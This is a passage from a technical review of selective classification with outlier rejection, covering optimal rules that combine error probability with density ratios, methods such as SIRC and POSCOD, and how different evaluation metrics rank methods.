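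Dividing both lines by p(in) p(x|in) turns the outlier terms into λb/L(x) and λd/L(x). Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

r(x) + μ/L(x) > a, with μ = λ(b − d).

If inliers never produce x, then L(x) = 0 and the classifier should always reject. When it answers, it should give the most probable inlier class. (The theorem also covers label losses that treat some mistakes as worse than others. In that case r(x) is the expected loss of the best label.)

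Narasimhan and colleagues reach the same rule with three weights that sum to 1: c_in for rejecting an inlier, c_out for accepting an outlier and the rest for a wrong label. Their classifier rejects when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out / L(x) > c_in.

Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out sum to 1, wrong labels cost nothing and the density-ratio rule remains.

The table shows r(x) + μ/L(x) for several values of μ. The classifier rejects the inputs with the highest values first.

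| Input | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.05 |
| D | 0.60 | 1.80 | 4.20 | 12.60 |

The classifier always rejects D first and A last, but B and C swap places at μ = 0.3. Suppose that rejecting an outlier incurs no loss and that answering one incurs the same loss as a wrong label. Then μ = λ, and the classifier should reject B before C if λ is below 0.3 and after C if it is above. In pure detection, the frequency of outliers and the losses assigned to errors affect only the threshold. Here they also affect the ranking, so an engineer can't choose the score before setting the losses.

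Costs are often hard to state, partly because the harm of a wrong label and the harm of a missed outlier may have different units. Franc and colleagues therefore also consider a user who wants as few mistakes as possible on the accepted inliers, while accepting at least a set share of inliers and at most a set share of outliers. The solution is again a threshold on r(x) + μ/L(x), and the two limits determine μ and the threshold. It doesn't depend on λ, so the user doesn't need to know how common outliers will be. A third version instead limits the share of outliers among the accepted inputs. Its solution does depend on λ, but belongs to the same family of rules.

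In the four-input example, suppose the classifier must accept at least 65% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers. Ranking by r accepts A and C, which lets through 35% of outliers and breaks the second limit. Ranking by L accepts every A and half of the Bs. This lets through only 7.5% of outliers, but 17.7% of the accepted inliers get a wrong label. The best solution accepts every A, 45% of the Cs and 27% of the Bs. It lets through the full 20% of outliers and lowers the error rate to 11.9%. This is the case μ = 0.3 with a threshold of 0.65, where B and C tie. In the version with costs, it doesn't matter what the classifier does at a tie, but here it must accept the right fractions of B and C to meet both limits.

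The conflict also appears with continuous inputs. Franc and colleagues constructed a problem with three classes of inliers, centred at −1, 1 and 3 on a line, and a narrow group of outliers centred at 3. The classifier is confident near 3, so Chow's rule accepts the region where the outliers are. They compared three fixed values of μ and a method that can choose any μ. The requirement was to accept at least 70% of inliers and at most 20% of outliers. The last column, OSCR, is the area under a curve that plots correct classification of accepted inliers against the share of outliers accepted.

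| Score | Wrong labels among accepted inliers | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/L(x) only | 15.7% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| r(x) + 0.2/L(x) | 14.3% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| r(x) only | Can't meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| r(x) + μ/L(x), free μ | 13.3% | 0.88 | 0.86 |

AUROC and OSCR rank the three fixed scores in opposite orders, even though every score is computed from the true densities. Reporting only one of these metrics therefore amounts to choosing which task matters. The last row does well in every column partly because μ can differ between columns, so it does not describe a single ranking that is best in all of them.

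### What s2 and s3 are optimal for

Bitterwolf and colleagues left open what s2 and s3 are optimal for. The theorem with costs gives an answer.

Suppose that every rejection costs c, whether the input is an inlier or an outlier. This is a reasonable assumption if each rejected case goes to a human expert whose time costs the same in both cases. In the theorem, a and d are then both c. Multiplying the rule through by p(in|x) gives the condition for rejecting:

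p(in|x) · r(x) + (1 − p(in|x)) · b > c.

The left side is the expected loss of answering. With m(x) for the largest class posterior, so that r(x) = 1 − m(x), two prices for answering an outlier give familiar results:

- If b = 1, the expected loss is 1 − p(in|x) · m(x), which is 1 − s2(x).
- If b = 1 − 1/K, it is 1 − 1/K − p(in|x) · (m(x) − 1/K), which is 1 − s3(x).

So s2 and s3 differ only in how bad the user considers an answer to an outlier. s2 is optimal if the user considers it exactly as bad as a wrong label, and s3 is optimal if the user considers it slightly less bad.

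Thresholding s3 assigns a loss of 1 − 1/K to answering on an outlier, which is the expected loss of a guess when the true label is equally likely to be any of the K classes. The threshold is therefore Chow's rule for a population whose outliers have random labels, which fits the earlier reading of uniform labels as random ones. A user who counts every answer to an outlier as a mistake should prefer s2, because under s3 such an answer counts as half a wrong label with two classes and 0.99 of one with 100 classes.

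For any price b, the expected loss of answering equals

b − p(in|x) · (m(x) − (1 − b)),

so the best ranking is by p(in|x) · (m(x) − (1 − b)). As b grows, the differences in m(x) matter less and less, and the ranking approaches that of s1. In the four-input example with λ = 1, B and C tie at b = 0.95. The price behind s2 is just above this value and the price behind s3, which is 0.75 for four classes, is below it. That is why s2 ranks B above C at λ = 1 and s3 does the opposite.

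A limit on the total number of rejections leads to the same family of rankings, since rejected inliers and rejected outliers use up the limit equally fast. Narasimhan and colleagues define combined rejection in this way. They weight accepted outliers by c_fn and wrong labels by 1 − c_fn, and cap the share of all test inputs the classifier may reject. Translated into the terms above, the price of answering an outlier is

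b = c_fn / (λ(1 − c_fn)).

In their main experiments, c_fn is 0.75 and half of the test inputs are outliers, so answering an outlier is penalized as much as three wrong labels. The ideal ranking for that benchmark orders inputs by p(in|x) · (m(x) + 2), which lies between s2 and s1.

These results assume λ is the true ratio of outliers to inliers after deployment, so a model trained with a different weight first needs the correction for λ described earlier.

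They also assume that rejecting an inlier and rejecting an outlier incur the same loss. If photographs of rare skin diseases have to go to a specialist anyway, rejecting one may add no loss, while rejecting a photograph of a common condition wastes an appointment. Take λ = 0.5, b = 1 and d = 0, which gives μ = 0.5. The combined rule gives 0.68 for B and 1.05 for C. If the loss for rejecting an inlier is 0.8, the classifier should classify B and reject C. But s2 is 0.369 for B and 0.475 for C, so any threshold on s2 that rejects C also rejects B.

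### When a high MSP is a reason to reject

Narasimhan and colleagues show that the optimal rule for detecting unseen classes can rank inputs in the opposite order to the MSP, even though one might expect the classifier to be unsure about an input from none of the known classes. Their setting has K + 1 classes, one of which is missing from training. Inputs from the K known classes are inliers, and those from the missing class are outliers.

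The probability of known class k in the full population is p(in|x) · p(k|x,in). The largest of these K probabilities is s2(x). An ordinary classifier, which has never seen the missing class, rescales the K probabilities to sum to 1, so at its optimum the MSP is

m(x) = s2(x) / p(in|x).

The less likely x is to be an inlier, the smaller the number that s2 is divided by. If detection is the only goal and the two errors are equally bad, the detector should reject x when p(in|x) < ½, which is the same condition as

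m(x) > 2 · s2(x).

The optimal rule therefore rejects inputs whose MSP is *above* a threshold. In the four-input example at λ = 1:

| Input | MSP | Threshold, 2 · s2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.73 | Accept |
| B | 0.40 | 0.69 | Accept |
| C | 0.95 | 0.63 | Reject |
| D | 0.40 | 0.06 | Reject |

The threshold differs between inputs, so the result does not justify rejecting every input with a high MSP. A and C have the same MSP, but only C is above its threshold. In the full population, the most likely known class has nearly the same probability for B (0.34) and C (0.32). C has a much higher MSP than B because most of C's remaining probability belongs to the missing class, which the classifier leaves out before rescaling. If two inputs have the same s2, the one with the higher MSP is always more likely to be an outlier.

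The MSP can also contain no information about outliers. Narasimhan and colleagues take the case in which all known classes are equally likely at x. The MSP is then 1/K however likely the missing class is, as with the common side of the euro coin. If this holds for every input, a threshold below 1/K accepts them all and a threshold above 1/K rejects them all. (The printed example reverses this inequality by mistake.) The optimal detector accepts some inputs and rejects others, so no threshold on the MSP can match it. Using the largest logit doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't trained on any information about the missing class either.

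This result shows what can happen, but not how often. A low MSP is a useful warning if images from the missing class mostly look like D, ambiguous between the known classes. This is presumably common, since the MSP does better than chance on many benchmarks. The MSP fails when the missing class closely resembles one known class, as dogs resembled cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

Narasimhan and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that the threshold should ideally apply to class probabilities in the full population, not those among inliers. The largest known-class probability in the full population is s2. This score suits the user described above, but detection alone requires p(in|x).

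### Four tasks and their rankings of methods

Researchers often use outlier detection to judge whether a method for estimating uncertainty works in general. Paplhám and colleagues tested this practice in July 2026 by comparing outlier detection with three other tasks. Selective prediction means abstaining on likely errors when all inputs are inliers. Active learning means choosing which unlabelled inputs to label next. The third task is finding inputs with high regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect model would avoid.

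Each task has its own optimal score:

- Detection needs the density ratio.
- Selective prediction needs the total expected loss of the model's prediction.
- The regret task needs only the avoidable part of that loss.
- Active learning, for a single label, needs the expected improvement over all inputs after retraining with that label.

For a model at its population optimum, the regret is zero and the total expected loss is r(x), as in Chow's rule. A real model can have positive regret, which adds to r(x). Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two images and cross-entropy loss. The first image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss of 0.69 is unavoidable. The second certainly shows a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55. The loss is 0.60, and a better model could avoid all of it. Selective prediction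 rejects the first image before the second, and the regret task does the reverse. A user who wants to limit both the total loss and the regret should rank inputs by a weighted average of the unavoidable and avoidable parts, with at least half of the weight on the avoidable part.

They also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which every optimal score has an exact formula. One region has noisy targets, another has a target that oscillates quickly, and a third has little training data. They used each score to select 20% of the inputs. Of the inputs selected by either the selective prediction score or the regret score, 26% were selected by both. The same overlap between selective prediction and each of the remaining tasks, including detection, was at most 1%.

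An evaluation of fourteen methods by Paplhám and colleagues helps show whether such differences matter for real methods. It used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The distribution of those labels serves as an estimate of the true class posterior, so the regret can be calculated. The near outliers came from CIFAR-100, and the far outliers were images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives rank correlations between the methods' rankings on the different tasks under cross-entropy, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

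| | Selective prediction | Regret | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, near outliers | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Detection, far outliers | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Selective prediction | – | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.96 | – | 0.18 |

With fourteen methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.54 to be significant at the 5% level, so the small correlations can't be distinguished from one another or from zero. Training noise alone doesn't explain them, though, because repeating the same task with a different random seed gave correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, and near and far detection had a correlation of 0.92.

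Four methods show how far the rankings diverge. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, while SWAG averages over versions of one network from late in training. DDU measures the density of an input's features, and an evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities.

| Method | Near detection | Selective prediction | Regret | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
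| Deep ensemble | 1st | 7th | 8th | 1st |
| DDU | 2nd | 5th | 5th | 13th |
| Evidential network | 5th | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| SWAG | 11th | 2nd | 2nd | 4th |

The ranks for selective prediction and regret measure how well a method orders its own predictions, not how good those predictions are. The evidential network ranks first on regret by this measure, but last if we add up the regret that remains at each level of coverage, because its predicted probabilities are poor. An engineer choosing a model to deploy would care about both the ordering and the quality of the predictions.

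The strong agreement between selective prediction and regret shows that tasks with different optimal scores can still rank methods alike. On CIFAR-10H, about 69% of the typical method's loss is avoidable, and sorting the images by total loss or by regret gives almost the same order. On a set of tree photographs, only 23% of the loss was avoidable for networks trained on the full spread of human labels, and the correlation between the selective-prediction and regret rankings of methods dropped to 0.25.

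The correlation between detection and regret also depends on the dataset and the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between near-outlier detection and regret is 0.18 with cross-entropy and 0.53 when the loss counts only wrong labels. For age estimation from photographs of faces, the correlation is 0.64 with near outliers and 0.47 with far ones. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a method will also identify its likely errors, and on some datasets it is almost no evidence.

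## Estimating a rule that rejects both

The optimal rule for combined rejection compares r(x) + μ/L(x) with a threshold. An ordinary classifier already provides an estimate of r(x), one minus its MSP. L(x) is harder to estimate, and the methods differ mainly in whether they estimate it from inliers only, a set of outliers, or an unlabelled mixture of both.

### Multiplying two scores

Choosing the best outlier detector can make it harder to reject both outliers and misclassified inliers, as Xia and Bouganis (2022) show in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. With 200 ImageNet classes as inliers and iNaturalist photographs as outliers, the energy of a ResNet-50 detected outliers better than its MSP did, because energy gave misclassified inliers scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. Energy did not separate the outliers any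 further from the correctly classified inliers than MSP did, so combined rejection got worse.

Their own method, SIRC, keeps the MSP and adjusts it with a second score h(x) computed from the network's features. One choice for h is the sum of the absolute feature values (the L1 norm). Another is minus the residual, which is the length of the part of the feature vector outside the subspace that inliers mostly occupy. If z(x) is the number of standard deviations by which h(x) exceeds its mean on inliers, SIRC with the recommended settings is

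−r̂(x) · (1 + e^(−3 − z(x))),

where r̂(x) is one minus the MSP. No outliers are needed to set it up. For a typical inlier the bracket is 1.05, so SIRC ranks typical inliers almost exactly as the MSP does. The bracket grows to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean and to 21 at six.

With a product, a very confident classifier can cancel any evidence from h. In the counterfeit-coin example, the classifier gives one country a probability of 1, so r̂ is zero and the counterfeit gets the highest possible score. A similar problem occurs in the four-input example, even if h is exactly log L. SIRC then gives A to D the scores −0.051, −0.623, −0.062 and −1.138, so it rejects B before C, the reverse of the optimal rule's order at μ = 1.

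Xia and Bouganis also considered a weighted sum of the MSP and h, but found that it lost too much of the MSP's ability to catch errors. This is consistent with the optimal rule, which adds μ/L rather than a multiple of log L. If h is log L, that term is μe^(−h), which behaves as they wanted SIRC to, staying almost constant for typical inliers and growing quickly as h falls.

### Adding them

Narasimhan and colleagues start from the optimal rule and plug in whatever estimates are available. Their black-box plug-in rejects x when

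(1 − c_in − c_out) · r̂(x) + c_out / ŝ(x) > c_in,

where ŝ is an existing detection score used in place of L, and the costs are the ones defined earlier. If both estimates are exact, this is the optimal rule. They prove that its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most four times the average of

Σₖ |p(k|x,in) − p̂(k|x)| + | L(x)/(1 + L(x)) − ŝ(x)/(1 + ŝ(x)) |,

taken over inliers and outliers in equal numbers. As a numerical guarantee this is weak. An average error of 0.07 in the second term alone allows an excess loss of 0.28, while rejecting every input costs only c_in. But the bound does show that ŝ must be close to L in value, whereas for pure detection it only has to rank inputs in the same order.

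Suppose ŝ is exactly ten times L. Its AUROC is still the best possible, but the rule behaves as if μ were a tenth of its intended value. With an intended μ of 1, it wrongly rejects B before C. Feature norms and residuals aren't designed to have the scale of a density ratio, and minus a residual can't be positive. The black-box plug-in therefore has the right form but isn't guaranteed to weight outlier evidence correctly.

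### Learning the ratio from outliers

Training on outliers lets one estimate the ratio directly. Narasimhan and colleagues use a decoupled loss, which trains a classifier and a discriminator with separate outputs, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did. If the outliers are mixed with inliers, the correction for contaminated data recovers L. Both estimates then go into the plug-in rule.

The July 2023 preprint by Narasimhan and colleagues also proposes a coupled loss, with an extra output for rejection. For cross-entropy it is

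E over inliers [−log q_y(x)] + (1 − c_in) · E over inliers [−log q_rej(x)] + c_out · E over outliers [−log q_rej(x)].

Each inlier trains both its own class and the reject class. At the population optimum, the output for class k is proportional to p(k|x,in) and the reject output to 1 − c_in + c_out/L(x). Rejecting whenever the reject output is the largest therefore means rejecting when

r(x) + c_out / L(x) > c_in,

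which is the optimal rule if a wrong label costs 1. With c_in = 0.8 and c_out = 0.5, the reject class has weights of 0.25, 0.28, 1.20 and 6.20 for A to D, against 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.40 for the most likely inlier class. The classifier accepts A and B and rejects C and D. A background class has no second term, so with that loss the costs enter only after training.

A reject class also works for text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trains a Llama-2 7B classifier to choose between "positive", "negative" and a third class of synthetic outliers. In a test with the ToxiGen dataset as outliers, rejecting 20% of all inputs removed 60% of the outliers, compared with 34% for DICE, a detection score that needs no outliers.

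### Results with and without training outliers

Narasimhan and colleagues compared these methods using CIFAR-100 as the inliers, an outlier penalty c_fn of 0.75 and a test set that was half outliers. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the loss per accepted input over all rejection rates, so lower is better. Rejecting at random would give at least 0.375. The learned plug-in uses the decoupled loss.

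| Method | Training outliers | House numbers | Places | LSUN | LSUN, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.323 | 0.388 | 0.344 |
| SIRC, residual | None | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0.383 | 0.311 |
| Black-box plug-in, L1 norm | None | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.245 |
| Black-box plug-in, residual | None | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.264 |
| Background class | Random web images | 0.287 | 0.314 | 0.254 | 0.212 | 0.257 |
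| Learned plug-in | Random web images | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.243 | 0.187 | 0.249 |
| Learned plug-in | Same source as the test | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

When the training outliers are random web images, a plug-in trained without outliers does best on three of the five test sets. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and test outliers, which gives the learned plug-in a poor estimate of the ratio. When the two match, the learned plug-in does best on every test set except house numbers, even though only 10% of its wild sample were outliers. The web-image sample was 90% outliers, which may be why the matched result is worse on resized LSUN. With matched outliers, the plug-in rule also beat a baseline trained with the decoupled loss by between 0.014 and 0.021 on every test set, so the rule itself seems to help.

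The black-box plug-in is less reliable than this table suggests. In the preprint, the residual version scored 0.461 on textures, far worse than the MSP's 0.350. The published version has 0.264 instead, but other failures remain. With ImageNet as the inliers, the residual version was best on five of eight outlier sets and worse than the MSP on the other three:

| Method | Textures | OpenImages-O | ImageNet-O | Celebrity faces |
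|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.220 | 0.203 | 0.325 | 0.241 |
| SIRC, L1 norm | 0.226 | 0.200 | 0.313 | 0.248 |
| Black-box plug-in, L1 norm | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| Black-box plug-in, residual | 0.252 | 0.215 | 0.378 | 0.145 |

The L1 version was worse than the MSP on all eight sets. SIRC with the same norm stayed within about 0.01 of the MSP throughout. Multiplying helps because an uninformative h changes SIRC very little, whereas a badly scaled term in a sum can outweigh the classifier's score.

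### What inliers alone cannot determine

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, ask whether better algorithms could remove the need for outlier data. They minimise

(1 − α) · (error rate on accepted inliers) + α · (share of outliers accepted),

while accepting at least a share t of inliers. The optimal score is again r(x) + μ/L(x), now with an explicit weight, μ = αt/(1 − α).

If an algorithm trains only on inliers and has at least two different selection rules to choose from, it provably cannot approach the optimum for every out-distribution, however many inliers it gets. This extends the result of Fang and colleagues on pure detection.

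The four-input example shows why. Take α = 0.5 and t = 0.8, so μ = 0.8. With the original outliers, the best rule accepts A and B. With the new outliers from the earlier section, which are mostly As, it accepts every A and C and half of the Bs. The inlier data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm given only those data can't determine which rule is best. SIRC and the black-box plug-in can still work if h or ŝ happens to suit the outliers.

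### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Franc, Paplham and Prusa therefore propose POSCOD, which trains on labelled inliers and an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers. Suppose the two samples are equally large and a share π of the mixture are inliers. The probability that x came from the labelled sample is

1 / (1 + π + (1 − π)/L(x)),

which can never exceed 1/(1 + π). An ordinary sigmoid can go up to 1, so it has the wrong shape. POSCOD replaces it with

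1 / (1 + a + exp(θ·φ(x))),

where φ(x) is the classifier's feature vector and training fits both a and θ. Here a estimates π, so the method needs no separate set of certain inliers. The formula is exact if the features of inliers and outliers are Gaussian with the same covariance.

Errors in π matter less here than when recovering L itself. The rule uses 1/L, which equals (1/M − π)/(1 − π), where M is the ratio of inliers to the mixture. Subtracting π shifts every input's score by the same amount, which a change in the threshold can offset. Only the factor 1/(1 − π) affects the ranking. Using 0.91 when π is 0.90 makes this factor 11% too large, which has the same effect as a slightly higher μ.

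As with the earlier correction, π is identifiable only if the out-distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the in-distribution. The four-input example does not meet this condition.

The next table gives results for an ImageNet classifier with α = 0.5. The metric, in per cent, is the area under the curve of combined loss against the share of inliers accepted, so lower is better. GradNorm and ASH are detection scores that need no outliers. POSCOD learned the ratio from a mixture that was half outliers.

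| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| MSP and GradNorm, SIRC | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
| MSP and ASH, added | 18.74 | 13.47 | 6.82 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
| Learned ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| MSP and learned ratio, SIRC | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
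| MSP and learned ratio, added | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The learned ratio alone is worse than the MSP on four of the five sets, yet adding the two gives a loss more than 40% lower than either gives alone. With ready-made detection scores, how the scores are combined matters much less, and SIRC sometimes does better than the sum.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to SIRC, because its default settings seem to hurt its results more than the multiplication does. In a related experiment with a ratio learned from clean outliers, Franc and colleagues tuned the constants of both combinations on the test data, and SIRC came within about 0.75 points of the sum on every set except textures and was slightly ahead on NINCO. The training outliers also came from the same datasets as the test outliers, so the experiments don't show how well POSCOD works on a new kind of outlier.

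### Two scores with a free weight or two thresholds

When the scale of a detection score is unknown, one can choose μ on validation data. Franc and colleagues (2023) call this a double-score method. They added the MSP to a nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) and set limits on the share of inliers rejected and outliers accepted. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the error rate on accepted inliers was 0.676% for the MSP, 0.665% for KNN and 0.652% for the two combined. The combination made only about two fewer errors than the MSP per 10,000 accepted inliers.

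The pair also matched the better of its two parts on the other metrics, with an AUROC of 89.6% and an OSCR of 97.7%. But as in the example with three Gaussian classes, this is almost guaranteed when μ can differ between metrics. Double-score pairs didn't always beat other detectors. For handwritten digits against clothing, the ReAct score had an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 97.6% for the better of two such pairs.

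*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds instead, accepting an input only if its detection score and its MSP both pass. This avoids the problem of scale, but it isn't optimal even with perfect scores. The optimal rule lets a very low r(x) compensate for a somewhat high 1/L(x), whereas separate thresholds accept an input that barely passes both tests and reject one that barely fails one test, however easily it passes the other.

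SIRC and the black-box plug-in were retested on a metric that counts accepted outliers and wrong labels equally. The table gives areas under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.59 | 368.07 | 241.44 | 98.15 |
| SIRC, L1 norm | 199.20 | 354.96 | 244.86 | 102.46 |
| Black-box plug-in, L1 norm | 202.61 | 368.10 | 244.49 | 101.96 |
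| SIRC, residual | 198.86 | 354.72 | 245.16 | 102.87 |
| Black-box plug-in, residual | 199.30 | 357.43 | 245.49 | 102.55 |

The plug-in's large lead over SIRC has disappeared, and on ImageNet both are slightly worse than the MSP. On CIFAR-100 the L1 plug-in is almost identical to the MSP. The scale of the norm is a likely reason. If the norm is large, its reciprocal is close to zero and the outlier term has almost no effect.

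Changing the training helped more than combining scores. A training recipe that used stronger image augmentation, sought flatter minima and averaged weights lowered the MSP's area with two thresholds from 202.38 to 173.45 on near outliers. Combining the MSP with the best second score lowered it only to 196.46.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to correct and wrong predictions rather than to inliers and outliers. The optimal score is then the density of correctly classified inputs divided by the density of wrongly classified ones. If answers on outliers count as wrong, the probability of a correct answer on input x is s2(x), and the ratio is proportional to s2/(1 − s2). This increases with s2, so their optimal score ranks inputs in the same order as s2.

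Their estimators compare an input's distance from correctly classified training examples with its distance from misclassified ones. They focus on covariate shift, such as paintings of known classes, where every input still has a correct label. The misclassified training examples include no inputs from unseen classes, so for detecting those inputs the method has the same limit as any other trained only on inliers.

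### What the metrics reward

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared scores from several research fields on a common task, rejecting failures whatever their cause. That benchmark used the area under the risk-coverage curve. Other metrics reward different things:

| Metric | What it rewards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Ranking inliers above outliers | Whether the accepted inliers get correct labels |
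| OSCR, as Franc and colleagues define it | Correct labels on accepted inliers at each share of outliers accepted | How many inliers the classifier rejects |
| Error rate within limits | Correct labels while meeting limits on both kinds of rejection error | Performance at other limits |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | Few failures per accepted input, averaged over rejection rates | The rejection rate the user needs |
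| Best F1 with two thresholds | Many correct answers and few failures | Whether anyone could find those thresholds without test outliers |

This is why AUROC and OSCR gave opposite rankings in the example with three Gaussian classes.

The area under the risk-coverage curve also gives too much weight to failures with very high scores, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. At each rejection rate, the curve divides the number of accepted failures by the number of accepted inputs. With 1,000 inputs, a failure ranked first therefore adds about eleven times as much to the area as one ranked 500th. Traub and colleagues divide by the total number of inputs instead, which reduces the ratio to about two. Their metric, AUGRC, is the average risk of an undetected failure, and it substantially changed the ranking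 of methods on five of six datasets.

Li, Sha and colleagues report the best F1 that any thresholds achieve on the test data, so adding a second score can never lower it. They also chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 and applied them to CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The second score still helped, with an F1 of 26.0% compared with 24.9% for the better single score. But thresholds chosen on the test data gave 31.9%, which a real system would not have reached.

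### Choosing a metric from the costs

Paplhám and colleagues argue that researchers should state which decision a score is meant to support. For a deployed classifier, the simplest metric is then the average cost of its decisions. Suppose an engineer must choose between two existing detectors for the four-input example. One rejects B and D, and the other rejects C and D. A wrong label costs 1, rejecting an inlier costs 0.2, rejecting an outlier costs nothing, and there is one outlier for every four inliers. The costs per inlier received are:

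| Rejected inputs | Wrong labels | Rejected inliers | Accepted outliers, price 1 | Total | Total if the price is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.033 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| C and D | 0.205 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The first detector is cheaper if accepting an outlier is as bad as a wrong label, and the second is cheaper if it is four times as bad. AUROC prefers the density ratio behind the second detector at either price. (Rejecting B, C and D would be cheaper still, at 0.14 and 0.18.)

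If the penalties for errors are unknown but the application has firm limits, such as accepting at least 80% of inliers and at most 10% of outliers, the natural metric is the error rate within those limits, which doesn't depend on the share of outliers in the test set. AUGRC is a reasonable summary for developing a general method, but its value depends on that share, and the ranking of methods can too. Xia and Bouganis found that the relative performance of detectors changed with the proportion of outliers, the relative penalty for accepting them, and the dataset they came from. A test set that is half outliers can therefore rank the wrong method first for a system where outliers are rare, unless the evaluation reweights the outliers to their expected frequency.
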